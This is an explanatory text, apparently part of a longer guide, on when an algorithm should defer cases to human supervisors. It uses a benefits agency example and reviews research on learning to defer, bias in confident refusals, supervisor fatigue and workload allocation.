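An algorithm that learns the records perfectly will give each of these applicants a 9.5% chance of being eligible and refuse them all. Its estimated chance of error is 9.5%, which is below both of the agency's thresholds, so no supervisor sees their cases. The real chance of error is 95%, so the agency wrongly refuses 950 people every year. These refusals make up almost half of group B's 2,000 errors.

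Less consistent discrimination would be easier to catch, because the algorithm would ask a supervisor about more of its victims. If officials had refused only half of the eligible applicants, the recorded chance of approval would be 0.475, and the algorithm would be unsure about all of them. Under the 15% rule, it stops asking about eligible applicants once officials have refused more than about 84% of them.

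Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. In held-out records from the same officials, 9.5% of these applicants received the benefit, exactly the rate the algorithm predicts, so it appears well calibrated. The error–coverage curve counts most wrongful refusals as correct, and the conformal guarantee covers the answer a past official would have given. The American health care algorithm that used costs as a stand-in for illness had the same weakness. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, such models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so uncertainty about costs could not have exposed the bias.

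One response is to check for unfairness separately from uncertainty. The system in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) also defers confident decisions that look discriminatory. It first searches for groups that the algorithm treats worse than otherwise similar people. For a person in one of these groups, it then compares the outcomes of the ten most similar people in a favoured group, such as white men, with those of the ten most similar people outside it. If the favoured group does much better, the system sends a confident decision to a reviewer along with the comparison. If the algorithm is also unsure, the system reverses the decision without asking anyone, which a benefits agency might find hard to justify.

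In a test on American income data, both this system and one based on uncertainty alone deferred about 20% of cases. With uncertainty alone, the largest gap between groups in the share of high earners wrongly classed as low earners was 40 percentage points. The fairness check reduced this gap to 20 points but lowered accuracy by about three points (see "Which groups get the supervisor's attention" for more on such differences). The check also depends on what counts as similar. If the agency treats a gap in the employment register as a relevant difference, it will find few non-migrants to compare with applicants who have worked only abroad.

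### Unfamiliar cases and the need for random reviews

Algorithms can also be confidently wrong about cases unlike any they have seen. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an image classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. It can separate the training pictures by colour alone, so it labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Rabanser and Papernot found that error–coverage curves moved further from the ideal as they corrupted test images more heavily, and when a cancer-detection model received tissue images from a different hospital. The agency's equivalent might be a new payslip format that its software misreads the same way every time.

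Confident mistakes can be damaging because, as *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) points out, organisations put few safeguards around decisions they believe are safe. The paper recommends looking for places where the algorithm makes more errors than its stated confidence implies. Lakkaraju and colleagues group similar confident cases, have a person check a few from each group, and return to the groups where mistakes turn up. On pictures of cats and dogs, this worked better than checking cases at random or starting with the least confident. The method assumes that the mistakes are clustered and that the available data can describe the clusters.

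An agency that reviews only uncertain cases won't find bias in the cases where the algorithm is confident, so some reviews have to come from a random sample of all applications.

Suppose the agency spends 500 of its 10,000 reviews on a random sample of the applications that the algorithm would otherwise decide alone. The sample will contain about 14 wrong decisions, including about five refusals of applicants who have worked only abroad. It replaces 500 reviews at the more confident end of the queue, which would have contained up to 78 wrong decisions, so in the short run more errors go uncorrected. But five wrongful refusals with the same feature would give the agency reason to examine all 1,000 such cases. With only 100 random reviews, the agency would have about a one in three chance of finding none of these refusals.

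The sample works only if supervisors judge each file by the legal conditions for the benefit. If they follow past practice instead, they may confirm all five refusals, and the agency would then take the sample as evidence that its algorithm was sound. "Getting more from each answer: audits, retraining and human feedback" covers how to design these samples and use their results.

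## Training a system to know when a person would do better

Chow's rule assumes the supervisor is equally likely to err on every case. But supervisors are better at some cases than others, and a case that is hard for the algorithm may be hard for them too. Learning to defer means training a deferral rule on data about where the algorithm and the supervisor each make mistakes, so that the system sends the supervisor the cases where a person would help most.

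### Comparing two chances of error

For a case x, let p(x) be the algorithm's chance of error and q(x) the supervisor's. The cost of asking is again c. Let s be 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it does not. Training looks for the rule with the lowest total, over all cases, of

(1 − s)·p(x) + s·(q(x) + c)

The best rule defers a case to the supervisor when the algorithm's expected loss, p(x), is greater than the supervisor's expected loss, q(x), plus a penalty for asking, c. This is Chow's rule with a supervisor whose error rate varies from case to case.

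Suppose the benefits agency has time for one more review today and must choose between two files. In one, a self-employed applicant has sent accounts so incomplete that nobody can be sure what they earned. In the other, an applicant has attached payslips from abroad, which the software reads badly but a supervisor can read.

| File | Algorithm's chance of error | Supervisor's chance of error | Expected errors prevented by asking |
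|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete accounts | 45% | 42% | 0.03 |
| Foreign payslips | 25% | 5% | 0.20 |

A rule based on confidence would send the supervisor the incomplete accounts, but asking about the payslips instead prevents almost seven times as many errors on average. If c is 0.05, the incomplete accounts aren't worth reviewing, because 0.42 + 0.05 is more than 0.45.

Most research on learning to defer assumes the supervisor decides without seeing the algorithm's proposal. If supervisors see the proposal first, their chance of error becomes p·(1 − d) + (1 − p)·h, where d and h can also vary from case to case. An agency that shows supervisors the proposal first should also do so when collecting training data.

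### Training the algorithm and the deferral rule together

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, in which a model either decides a case or passes it to a decision-maker, who may have extra information but may also be biased or inconsistent. The paper gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of skin cancer. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should decide these cases itself, despite its uncertainty.

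The model is a neural network with two outputs for each case, a prediction and a probability of deferring to a person. Training adjusts both together to reduce the expected loss of the final decision, whether the network or the person makes it. A wrong prediction adds little to this loss if the network will almost certainly defer the case, so training can concentrate on the cases the network will decide itself.

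Madras and colleagues also add a fairness term to the loss. It is a chosen weight multiplied by

D = ½ × (difference in false positive rates + difference in false negative rates)

where both differences are between two groups. If the agency wrongly approved 4% of ineligible people in group A and 6% in group B, and wrongly refused 3% and 11% of eligible people, D would be 5 percentage points. A larger weight gives up more accuracy for a smaller D. Because D covers the supervisor's decisions as well as the algorithm's, training can respond to a biased supervisor by deferring fewer cases from the group that the supervisor treats badly.

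They tested the method on two sets of real records. The first was COMPAS, a collection of American court data published by ProPublica, which they used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with race as the protected characteristic. The second came from health insurance. They used it to predict whether patients had any of the illnesses counted in a common index of mortality risk, with age as the protected characteristic.

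The decision-makers were also neural networks, trained with information that the deferring model did not have: whether the defendant later reoffended violently, for the court data, and the patient's main condition, for the health data. The basic decision-maker was wrong in 24% of court cases and 16% of health cases, while a model working alone was wrong in 29% and 21%. Madras and colleagues then made a highly biased version by rewarding unequal error rates during training, and an inconsistent version by reversing 30% of the basic decision-maker's answers about younger defendants or male patients.

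With the accurate decision-maker, learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than a model trained with a fixed penalty for each question, mostly by improving fairness. With the biased decision-maker, the system partly offset the bias by deferring at different rates for the two groups, and it also adjusted how often it deferred overall.

The inconsistent decision-maker was less accurate than the model, but the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone because the system deferred more cases from the subgroup where the decision-maker was reliable. Among four subgroups defined by the protected characteristic and the decision-maker's reliability, the systems with the highest overall accuracy also had the highest accuracy for the worst-off subgroup.

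These results show what the method can do when a decision-maker's weaknesses are stable and easy to describe. In the court data, though, the extra information gave an advantage that no real supervisor has. It partly revealed the outcome being predicted, since anyone who reoffended violently had reoffended.

### "Defer" as one more answer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that a system trained with a version of the earlier loss never deferred in a test on small photographs. As the network fitted its training images, its loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so training never favoured deferring.

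Their alternative treats "defer" as an extra answer. The agency's network would give a score to each of three options: approve, refuse and defer. A standard formula turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If y is the right answer, m is the supervisor's answer and w is the share given to an option, the loss for one training case is

L = −log w(y) − [m = y]·log w(defer)

where [m = y] is 1 if the supervisor was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards a larger share for the right answer. The second rewards a larger share for deferring, but only when the supervisor was right. When the supervisor was wrong, raising the share of the right answer leaves less for deferring.

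Let a be the supervisor's chance of being right about a case. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the share of each ordinary answer settles at its chance of being right divided by 1 + a, and the share of "defer" settles at a/(1 + a). For an applicant with a 0.6 chance of being eligible and a supervisor with a 0.9 chance of being right, the shares are 0.32 for approval, 0.21 for refusal and 0.47 for deferral. The system picks the largest share, so it defers when the supervisor is more likely to be right than its own best answer. To fit a review budget, the agency could rank cases by how far the score for deferring exceeds the highest other score, and send the top 10,000 to supervisors.

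A simpler method trains one model to do the task and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compares their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag found that their single network did better, especially with little data. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who recognised five of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed the rest, the single network reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the two models. With all 50,000 images, its average advantage across experts was only about one percentage point.

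Better accuracy did not make decisions fairer. In a test on offensive tweets, comparing confidence roughly doubled the classifier's gap in false alarms between African-American English and other tweets, even though the simulated expert treated the two groups almost equally. The new loss was not significantly better than that method on discrimination. "Which groups get the supervisor's attention" covers how deferral creates such gaps.

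Results with real experts are less impressive. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. Ordinary learning to defer was 92.0% accurate, the same as the AI alone and almost the same as the radiologists, at 91.9%. It beat both by one to four points on two larger collections, but the researchers had simulated the AI's errors in those.

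The small sample may explain the failure, and so may the researchers' decision to pool the answers of up to ten radiologists into one artificial expert, which hid differences between individuals. Sun and colleagues also tested a version that could show the radiologist the AI's output. There, a simple network that predicted when each option would be right reached 97.5%, while the best network trained on a loss with formal guarantees reached 94.4%. Those guarantees apply when there is plenty of data, and there were only 324 images.

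### More than one supervisor

An agency with several supervisors must also decide whom to ask. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), researchers extended the single-expert losses to several experts in 2023. The obvious extension gives each supervisor a separate "defer" option and adds a term to the loss for every supervisor who was right.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, explain why this can go wrong. The system divides one total among all the options. If approval has a 0.9 chance of being right and one supervisor has a 0.8 chance, approval's share settles at 0.9/1.8, or 0.50. With five such supervisors it falls to 0.9/5, or 0.18, even though the applicant is the same. The options stay in the right order, so in theory the decisions are still the best ones. During training, however, a case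 that all five supervisors got right counts six times as much as one they all got wrong. Earlier in 2026, Liu and colleagues had shown that adding experts, even redundant ones, can leave the classifier poorly trained.

Liu and colleagues proposed rewarding only the highest-scoring supervisor among those who were right. But this lowers the scores of the others who were right, and a small early lead can become permanent. For example, the agency might have one supervisor who reads Arabic payslips and several generalists who do well on most files. If a generalist happened to score higher early in training, the system might rarely learn to use the specialist.

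Montreuil and colleagues separate the estimates instead. One part of the network estimates the chance that each answer is right, and these chances add up to 1. Another part estimates each supervisor's chance of being right, independently of the other supervisors. The system then compares the best answer with the best supervisor. In tests on clothing pictures, this loss beat the additive one in all 36 matched comparisons, and in artificial data it kept rare specialists in use. The tests used standard benchmarks rather than the work of an actual team.

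A rule that always picks the best supervisor could overload that person. Nguyen et al., in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, and Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues build limits on human workload into the training. The section "Sharing limited supervisor hours among cases" covers this problem.

### Learning a supervisor's strengths from few answers

All of these methods need many cases for which both the right answer and the supervisor's own answer are known. At 15 minutes a file, one supervisor would need 1,250 hours to answer 5,000 applications, which is half of the agency's review hours for a year. A new colleague would have to repeat the work. Old review records help only partly, because they cover only the cases that the previous deferral rule selected.

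The answers a system is trained to treat as correct can be an even bigger problem. Of the 1,000 applicants who have worked only abroad, 950 are eligible, but past officials approved only 95. If the agency treats the officials' decisions as correct, an algorithm that refuses everyone appears to be right about 905 applicants, while a perfect supervisor appears to be right about only 145 (the 95 who were approved and the 50 who are ineligible). A system learning to defer would then keep these files away from the supervisor who could correct the decisions, and favour one who shared the officials' prejudice. The agency needs fresh, carefully checked decisions for at least some of its training cases.

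If the right answers are sound, a system may need surprisingly few answers from the supervisor. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. Train a network on cases with known right answers, so that it can summarise each case in a useful form.
2. Use these summaries and a few of the expert's answers to train a second model that predicts whether the expert will be right. This model also learns from cases the expert has not seen. When it is confident about one, it has to make the same prediction after the image is distorted.
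3. Use the second model to fill in artificial expert answers for all the remaining cases, and train the deferral system on the full set.

The second model predicts only "right" or "wrong", which is easier than predicting the exact mistake. Hemmer and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays using real radiologists' answers, and treated a panel's agreed judgment as the right answer. With only six of a radiologist's answers for each class, every deferral method they tried was more accurate than either the AI or the radiologist alone. On average, accuracy was 98.96% of that achieved with all of the radiologist's answers.

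That is more encouraging than the result from Sun and colleagues, but it does not mean a system can easily adapt to any individual. In an earlier attempt, *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning* (2021), adjusting a general system to particular people did not consistently improve its predictions of real experts.

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, train one system for a population of supervisors. A network takes a small set of a person's past answers, along with the correct ones, and summarizes where that person tends to go wrong. The summary helps create artificial answers for training and later lets the system adjust to a new supervisor without retraining.

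In their main tests, Ramgolam and colleagues simulated ten experts who each labelled about 80% of images correctly. With 100 answers from each expert, the system was about 89% accurate on small photographs, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and 82% for the experts. The system had never seen half of these experts during training, and used 50 of their past answers to adjust. However, the researchers deliberately used a weak classifier so that the experts would have something to add.

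The method also works less well when experts have limited ability or answer inconsistently. When the simulated experts recognised only two of the ten kinds of object, the combined system did worse than the classifier alone, by 0.9 to 3.6 points depending on the version. The expert's first few answers also have to be consistent, meaning always right or always wrong about a given kind of case. A benefits supervisor who reads foreign payslips correctly on some days and not on others would not meet that condition.

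### Supervisors whose accuracy changes over time

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) drops the assumption that a supervisor's accuracy stays fixed. It cites a study of 197 radiologists at reading workshops, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. But in English breast screening, false alarms fell as experts worked through a session, so a system cannot assume that people always get worse as they work.

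The new rule compares the algorithm's confidence with the supervisor's chance of being right at that moment. In one version, the network has a separate "defer" output for each position in a sequence of cases. In the other, the network carries information forward from case to case, including whether the supervisor was right on the last case deferred to them.

For the main test, Mou and colleagues simulated three experts, basing each one's accuracy on the record of a real person labelling photographs. The version with memory raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for one, from 91.5% to 93.7% for another, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. When they replayed the three people's actual answers, 200 from each, the gains were similar, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

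The method also improved results on chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in those tests were simulated. For the X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the changes in accuracy over a working week to make differences between methods easier to see.

Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of accuracy over time. Withholding all feedback about whether the expert had been right lowered performance by at most 0.36 points in the photograph test. That is fortunate for a benefits agency, which may not learn of a supervisor's mistake until an appeal months later. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped in a way the system had not seen in training.

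A system can check a supervisor's accuracy only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring while the supervisor is performing badly, it may not detect when the supervisor improves, so it needs to defer occasionally even when its estimate of their accuracy is low. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use these accuracy records to monitor individual workers. And when the algorithm rates the supervisor as less reliable, it decides more cases itself, which reduces human oversight and means an error in that rating would go unnoticed.

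### When the choice of cases changes the supervisor's accuracy

Even a rule that allows for tiredness usually assumes that how well supervisors judge a file doesn't depend on which other files they receive. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in August.

The researchers first examined which cases three deferral rules pass to a person. One rule defers the least confident predictions, another compares the model's confidence with that of a model of the human, and the third is trained together with the classifier. In a set of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the rules deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the cases with a collapsed lung.

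That alone does not make the queue lopsided. If collapsed lungs were as rare among the new cases, they would make up only about 12 to 16% of the deferred ones, a more even mix than in the population. A hospital may also want extra attention given to a rare and dangerous condition.

The queue becomes lopsided when a type of case is rare in the training data but common among new cases. Pesenti and colleagues created this mismatch in three other datasets by removing examples of one class from the training data. The table shows that class's share of deferred cases before and after the removal.

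| Data | Least confident | Compared confidence | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy images | 53% → 91% | 46% → 67% | 51% → 90% |
| Offensive tweets | 47% → 92% | 50% → 90% | 47% → 93% |
| Small photographs (ten classes) | 7% → 27% | 7% → 33% | 6% → 30% |

A class here is a correct answer, such as "approve", not a group of people. The same effect could occur at a benefits agency if a new law made many more applicants eligible than in its past files. The algorithm would then be uncertain about many of the newly eligible applicants, and supervisors would receive a long run of files that they should approve.

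To see how people respond to such a queue, the researchers recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who had not left the browser tab more than once. Each classified 150 galaxy images as "smooth" or "non-smooth", after reading that an AI had passed them on. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third 90% non-smooth ones. All the images came from the same two pools. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy but did not learn whether their answers were right.

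People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy made up most of their queue. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 72% of the time in the balanced group, 62% when most galaxies were smooth and 79% when most were non-smooth, although the difference between 72% and 79% was not statistically significant. For non-smooth galaxies, the odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high in the balanced group as in the mostly non-smooth group.

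Overall accuracy was 75% with the balanced queue and 65 to 66% with the lopsided ones. A test that gave both kinds of galaxy equal weight found no difference between the groups, because better results on the rare kind offset worse results on the common one. But most galaxies in a lopsided queue are the common kind, so the losses outweigh the gains. Accuracy did not change over the session, so tiredness and slow learning are unlikely explanations.

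This is the reverse of the pattern in baggage searches, where people miss the rare item. Pesenti and colleagues think the cause may be the test-taker's effect, named after students who doubt a correct answer because they have already chosen the same letter several times in a row. People expect a mixture, so they distrust a long run of one answer. The participants' answers fit this account, since the group for whom 90% of the galaxies were smooth can have called no more than about 66% of the galaxies smooth.

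There was further evidence in the lopsided groups, where participants who switched answers between images were less accurate after longer runs of the same answer. The balanced group did not show this pattern. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because after a long run of "smooth" the only possible switch is to "non-smooth", which will usually be wrong if 90% of the galaxies are smooth. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

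The drop in accuracy is a problem for learning to defer, whatever its cause. A system trained on people's answers to a balanced set would predict that they classify 72% of smooth galaxies correctly. If its rule then sent them mostly smooth galaxies, their accuracy on those galaxies would fall to 62%, and some of the deferrals would no longer be worthwhile. In the objective, q(x) therefore depends on the rule that training is meant to choose.

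Benefits supervisors may be less affected than people who have just learned to classify galaxies. They know their subject, and a file gives them more information than a single picture. They also may have no reason to expect equal numbers of approvals and refusals. But like the galaxy classifiers, they seldom find out whether they were right, so a mistaken expectation could last.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the cases they receive may be unevenly mixed and designing deferral rules that allow for the effect, but they tested neither idea. An agency that changes its deferral rule would also need to measure d and h again on the new queue, since supervisors may perform differently on it.

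## Sharing limited supervisor hours among cases

A system that uses Chow's rule or learning to defer considers each case separately, with a fixed penalty for asking a supervisor. When supervisors have a fixed number of hours, reviewing one file takes time from others, so whether it is worth reviewing depends on which other files are waiting.

Suppose a supervisor at the benefits agency has 30 minutes left today. Reviewing one complicated file would take all 30 minutes and prevent 0.30 errors on average. Five simpler files would take six minutes each, and each review would prevent 0.12 errors on average. Ranking files by the errors each review prevents would put the complicated one first, but reviewing the five simpler ones would prevent twice as many errors (0.60) in the same time.

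### A price for each minute

Let gᵢ be the gain from reviewing case i, meaning the number of errors the review prevents on average, and let tᵢ be the minutes it takes. Let aᵢ be 1 if the system sends the case to a supervisor and 0 if it does not. With T minutes available, the agency wants to maximize

Σ aᵢ·gᵢ, while keeping Σ aᵢ·tᵢ ≤ T

For supervisors who check the algorithm's proposal, the gain is p·d − (1 − p)·h, as in the earlier formula. An agency that considers some errors worse than others can instead measure the gain by the harm prevented.

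To solve the problem, put a price λ on each minute of supervisor time. A review's net gain is then gᵢ − λ·tᵢ, and the agency should review every case where this is positive, which means every case where

gᵢ / tᵢ > λ

The agency reviews a file only if doing so prevents more errors per minute than a set threshold. If the threshold is too low, the chosen files need more than T minutes, so the agency raises it until they just fit. No other selection that fits into T minutes can prevent more errors, because the chosen files already use all the time and any replacement would prevent no more errors per minute than the threshold. In the example, reviewing the complicated file prevents 0.01 errors per minute and reviewing the simple ones prevents 0.02, so any threshold between the two selects the simple files.

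The rule can fail when files do not fit exactly into the time available. If a supervisor had 30 minutes and could choose only between a six-minute file with a gain of 0.13 and the 30-minute file with a gain of 0.30, following the rule would mean reviewing the short one and leaving 24 minutes unused. Over a budget of 2,500 hours this hardly matters, because the loss is never more than the gain from one file. For a single afternoon, the agency can compare the few possible combinations.

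The agency can also use the last review that fits into its time budget to estimate what extra staff would be worth. If that review takes 15 minutes and prevents 0.05 errors, the rate is 0.2 errors prevented per hour. Reviewing a 45-minute file must then prevent at least 0.15 errors to justify the time, while a five-minute file needs to prevent only 0.017. If the agency values the harm of a wrong decision at £200, as before, another hour of review is worth £40.

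Ranking by gain per minute disadvantages people whose files take longer to review. If foreign documents double the review time, the applicant's file needs twice the gain to get the same priority. The section "Which groups get the supervisor's attention" discusses this problem further.

### More than one supervisor

With several supervisors, both the gain and the time depend on who does the review. If supervisor j has Tⱼ minutes, the agency maximizes

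Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·gᵢⱼ, while keeping Σᵢ aᵢⱼ·tᵢⱼ ≤ Tⱼ for every supervisor

and sends each case to at most one person. Choosing the best supervisor for each case would break these limits, because an excellent supervisor would receive almost everything. Filling that person's day with the largest gains can also waste their time. Suppose an experienced supervisor and a new colleague each have time for one more file:

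| File | Gain if the experienced supervisor reviews it | Gain if the new colleague reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign payslips | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Disputed tenancy | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Giving the payslips to the experienced supervisor and the tenancy file to the new colleague prevents 0.40 errors in total. The reverse assignment prevents 0.30, even though it includes the largest single gain in the table, which comes from the experienced supervisor reviewing the tenancy file. The experienced supervisor is better at both, but the advantage is three times as large for the payslips.

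Prices also work here if each supervisor has a separate one. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove this when each decision-maker, human or AI, must handle a set share of the cases. The best policy subtracts each decision-maker's price from their chance of being right about a case, then assigns the case to the one with the highest result. If one supervisor works alongside one algorithm and can handle 10% of the cases, the supervisor should receive the 10% where their advantage over the algorithm is largest. Because this version counts cases rather than minutes, it would not distinguish the six-minute files from the 30-minute one.

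### DeCCaF: assigning a day's work at once

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) introduce DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints), a system for assigning cases to a team of fraud analysts.

DeCCaF first estimates where each analyst goes wrong. Many earlier methods needed every analyst's answer to every training case, but in most offices only one person handles each case. DeCCaF therefore trains a single model on the whole team's past decisions. The model takes the details of a case and the identity of the analyst who decided it, and estimates the chance that the analyst was right. It can use colleagues' records to fill gaps in one analyst's history. A separate classifier estimates the chance of fraud. Training either model requires the right answers to past cases, so biased records would skew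 its estimates, as they would in any other system that learns to defer.

The system also accounts for the fact that missing a fraud usually costs a bank more than rejecting an honest customer. In the central scenario, a false alarm costs 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, so about 18 false alarms cost as much as one missed fraud. During training, each honest application has a weight of 0.057 and each fraudulent one a weight of 1, so that both models are penalized more for missing a fraud than for raising a false alarm.

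Finally, DeCCaF assigns a whole batch of cases, such as one day's work. It uses constraint programming, which searches for the best combination of choices that satisfies a list of conditions. Every case must go to one analyst or receive an automatic decision, and nobody may receive more cases than they can handle. The solver looks for the assignment with the highest total chance of correct decisions. Finding the best assignment for a large batch can take a very long time, but Alves and colleagues saw no significant improvement after 60 seconds. Only this stage uses the analysts' capacities, so if someone is ill, the manager can change one number without retraining the models.

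The cost weights affect the training, but the solver then counts every case equally. It may therefore give an analyst's last free place to a case where a mistake would matter little instead of one with much more at stake. Multiplying each case's estimate by its expected cost would correct this.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on computer-generated bank-account applications based on anonymised real ones. About 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these about equally among nine analysts and the classifier. The tests covered six scenarios, combining two alert rates with three cost ratios. The main competing method trained a separate model for each analyst and sent each case to the best analyst, or to the next best if that person had no capacity left.

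On average, DeCCaF reduced errors, weighted by severity, by 8.4%. It did significantly better than the rival in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, where false alarms were given the least weight and the system flagged the fewest applications, it was no better than assigning cases at random. DeCCaF differed from the rival in both how it modeled the analysts and how it assigned cases, so the results do not show how much each difference contributed.

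The nine analysts were synthetic. The researchers generated the analysts' decisions with formulas that made errors more or less likely depending on the details of the application. The results therefore show that the method can use differences between analysts when those differences follow a pattern. The 50 analysts in FiFAR, a related public dataset for research on fraud review, are also synthetic. Alves and colleagues left fairness between groups of applicants for future work.

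If the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise, and a manager may wrongly conclude that their work has got worse. To avoid this unfairness to staff, Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and also supply new training data.

### Building workload limits into training

Nguyen et al. instead control workload during training, by setting a minimum and maximum share of cases for each expert and for the AI. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates which decision-maker should handle each past case, adjusts these estimates just enough to bring every share within its limits, and then updates the networks to match the adjusted estimates.

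A penalty for using each expert would be simpler in principle, but Nguyen et al. found it hard to set one during training. Reaching the desired split of work sometimes took many attempts, and sometimes they never reached it. They had similar trouble with a penalty for missing a target. When they wanted the AI to decide 20% of cases, it decided none with a weak penalty and all of them with a strong one. Searching for a value between the two did not work either.

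They also worry about fairness to experts. When radiologists receive a fixed salary, sending more cases to the most accurate one means more work for the same pay. The extra work can also be dangerous. They cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50.

The tests included real experts' labels for chest X-rays and microscope images. The method matched or beat earlier ones, even when many of the experts' labels were missing. But the limits apply to average shares in the training data, so a benefits supervisor could still be overloaded on a day with unusual applications.

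### When cases arrive over time

An agency cannot always wait for a full batch, and it does not know which applications will arrive tomorrow. Wu and colleagues therefore adjust the prices as cases arrive. A supervisor's price rises when they receive a case and falls when a case goes elsewhere. With a target share of 10% and the researchers' usual setting, one case raises the price from zero to 0.45, so the supervisor receives the next case only if they are at least 45 percentage points more likely than the algorithm to be right. Each case that goes elsewhere lowers the price by 0.05.

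The method learns each decision-maker's strengths as it assigns cases. In tests on images, text and tables of data, it made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares. Most of the decision-makers were AI models, but one test used a person's recorded answers to noisy pictures. The main version assumes the right answer is available immediately after each decision, which is rarely true of benefit claims.

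On a set of bank marketing data, waiting to assign cases in batches of 100 produced slightly fewer errors than assigning them one by one. Very large batches did worse because the system had to wait longer to learn from its results.

A system can also use the length of the queue to decide which cases to send to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem on social media platforms. They cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Under their rule, a post joins the review queue only if the expected harm that a review would prevent is greater than the estimated harm from delaying other posts. That estimated harm rises with the number of similar posts already waiting, so the system becomes more selective on busy days. A fixed threshold would create long queues on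 busy days and leave reviewers idle on quiet ones.

They also warn against choosing posts for review because the average harm for their type is close to the borderline. One type of post might always be slightly harmful, while in another type nine in ten posts are harmless and the tenth is very harmful. The first type is closer to the borderline, but the platform can remove all of it without asking anyone. A review is more useful for the second type, because the average doesn't show that some of the posts are very harmful.

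A review also gives the system a label that can improve later decisions. Lykouris and Weng therefore reserve one place in the queue for a post whose label would be especially informative. They prove that their rule performs much better than AI or human review alone when posts stay online for a long time, and in simulations it also beat rules that ignore congestion. They assume that reviewers always recognise a post's true harm, and they did not test the rule with real reviewers.

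Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply a similar idea to language models that can pass questions to experts. The system should defer a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer is greater than the cost of the review plus the future cost of a longer queue. The second part is easiest to calculate when no more questions are coming. If each waiting question costs k per time step and the experts finish one with probability μ in each step, clearing a queue of b questions costs

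k·b(b + 1) / (2μ)

on average. Adding the bth question therefore costs k·b/μ, so the 20th costs 20 times as much as the first. Suppose k is 0.002, μ is 0.5 and a review costs 0.05, where a wrong answer costs 1. With an empty queue, the system should ask when the chance of error is above 5.4%. With 19 questions waiting, the threshold is 13%.

Initially, the system has no data on how reliable the model's confidence is. It gets that data only from the questions it defers, because experts don't check the other answers. If it overestimated the model's accuracy early on, it would stop deferring questions and might never correct the error. Saketos and colleagues therefore make it assume the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the answers so far. As a result, it defers more questions at first, although it still takes the length of the queue into account.

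They tested the method on maths and medical questions with known answers, using Qwen language models. Allowing for the queue made a large difference when the experts were slow and none when they finished every question before the next arrived. The tests treated the experts as always right, so they involved no human judgment. If a benefits agency used the method with prejudiced supervisors, the system would learn to treat the algorithm as wrong whenever it disagreed with their prejudice.

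Supervisors also take holidays, change jobs and learn new skills. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assigning cases when a team's members and abilities change. For each case, the system either answers itself or chooses an available team member, and it gets feedback only on whether that choice was right. In the main test, it sorted 100,000 news articles into four topics with help from three simulated experts. Each expert knew two topics at first and gradually switched to the other two. The system learned to send articles to experts who were likely to classify them correctly, even as their knowledge changed.

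To keep learning, the system makes some choices at random. In this test, half of the first 400 choices were random. That share fell to about 3% by the end, and the system made roughly 6,100 random choices in total. In some of these, it gave an article a random label. A benefits agency could not approve or refuse people at random, so its system would have to learn by sending extra cases to supervisors, which would take up part of the review budget.

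### When each review makes the next one worse

Dang and colleagues allow an expert's accuracy to change over time, but not in response to the number of cases the system sends. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that accuracy depends on how many cases a person has already reviewed in the session. It rises briefly as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. Deferring a case therefore makes the supervisor less accurate later on. It may be best to let the algorithm decide a moderately difficult case now so that the supervisor is fresher for a harder one.

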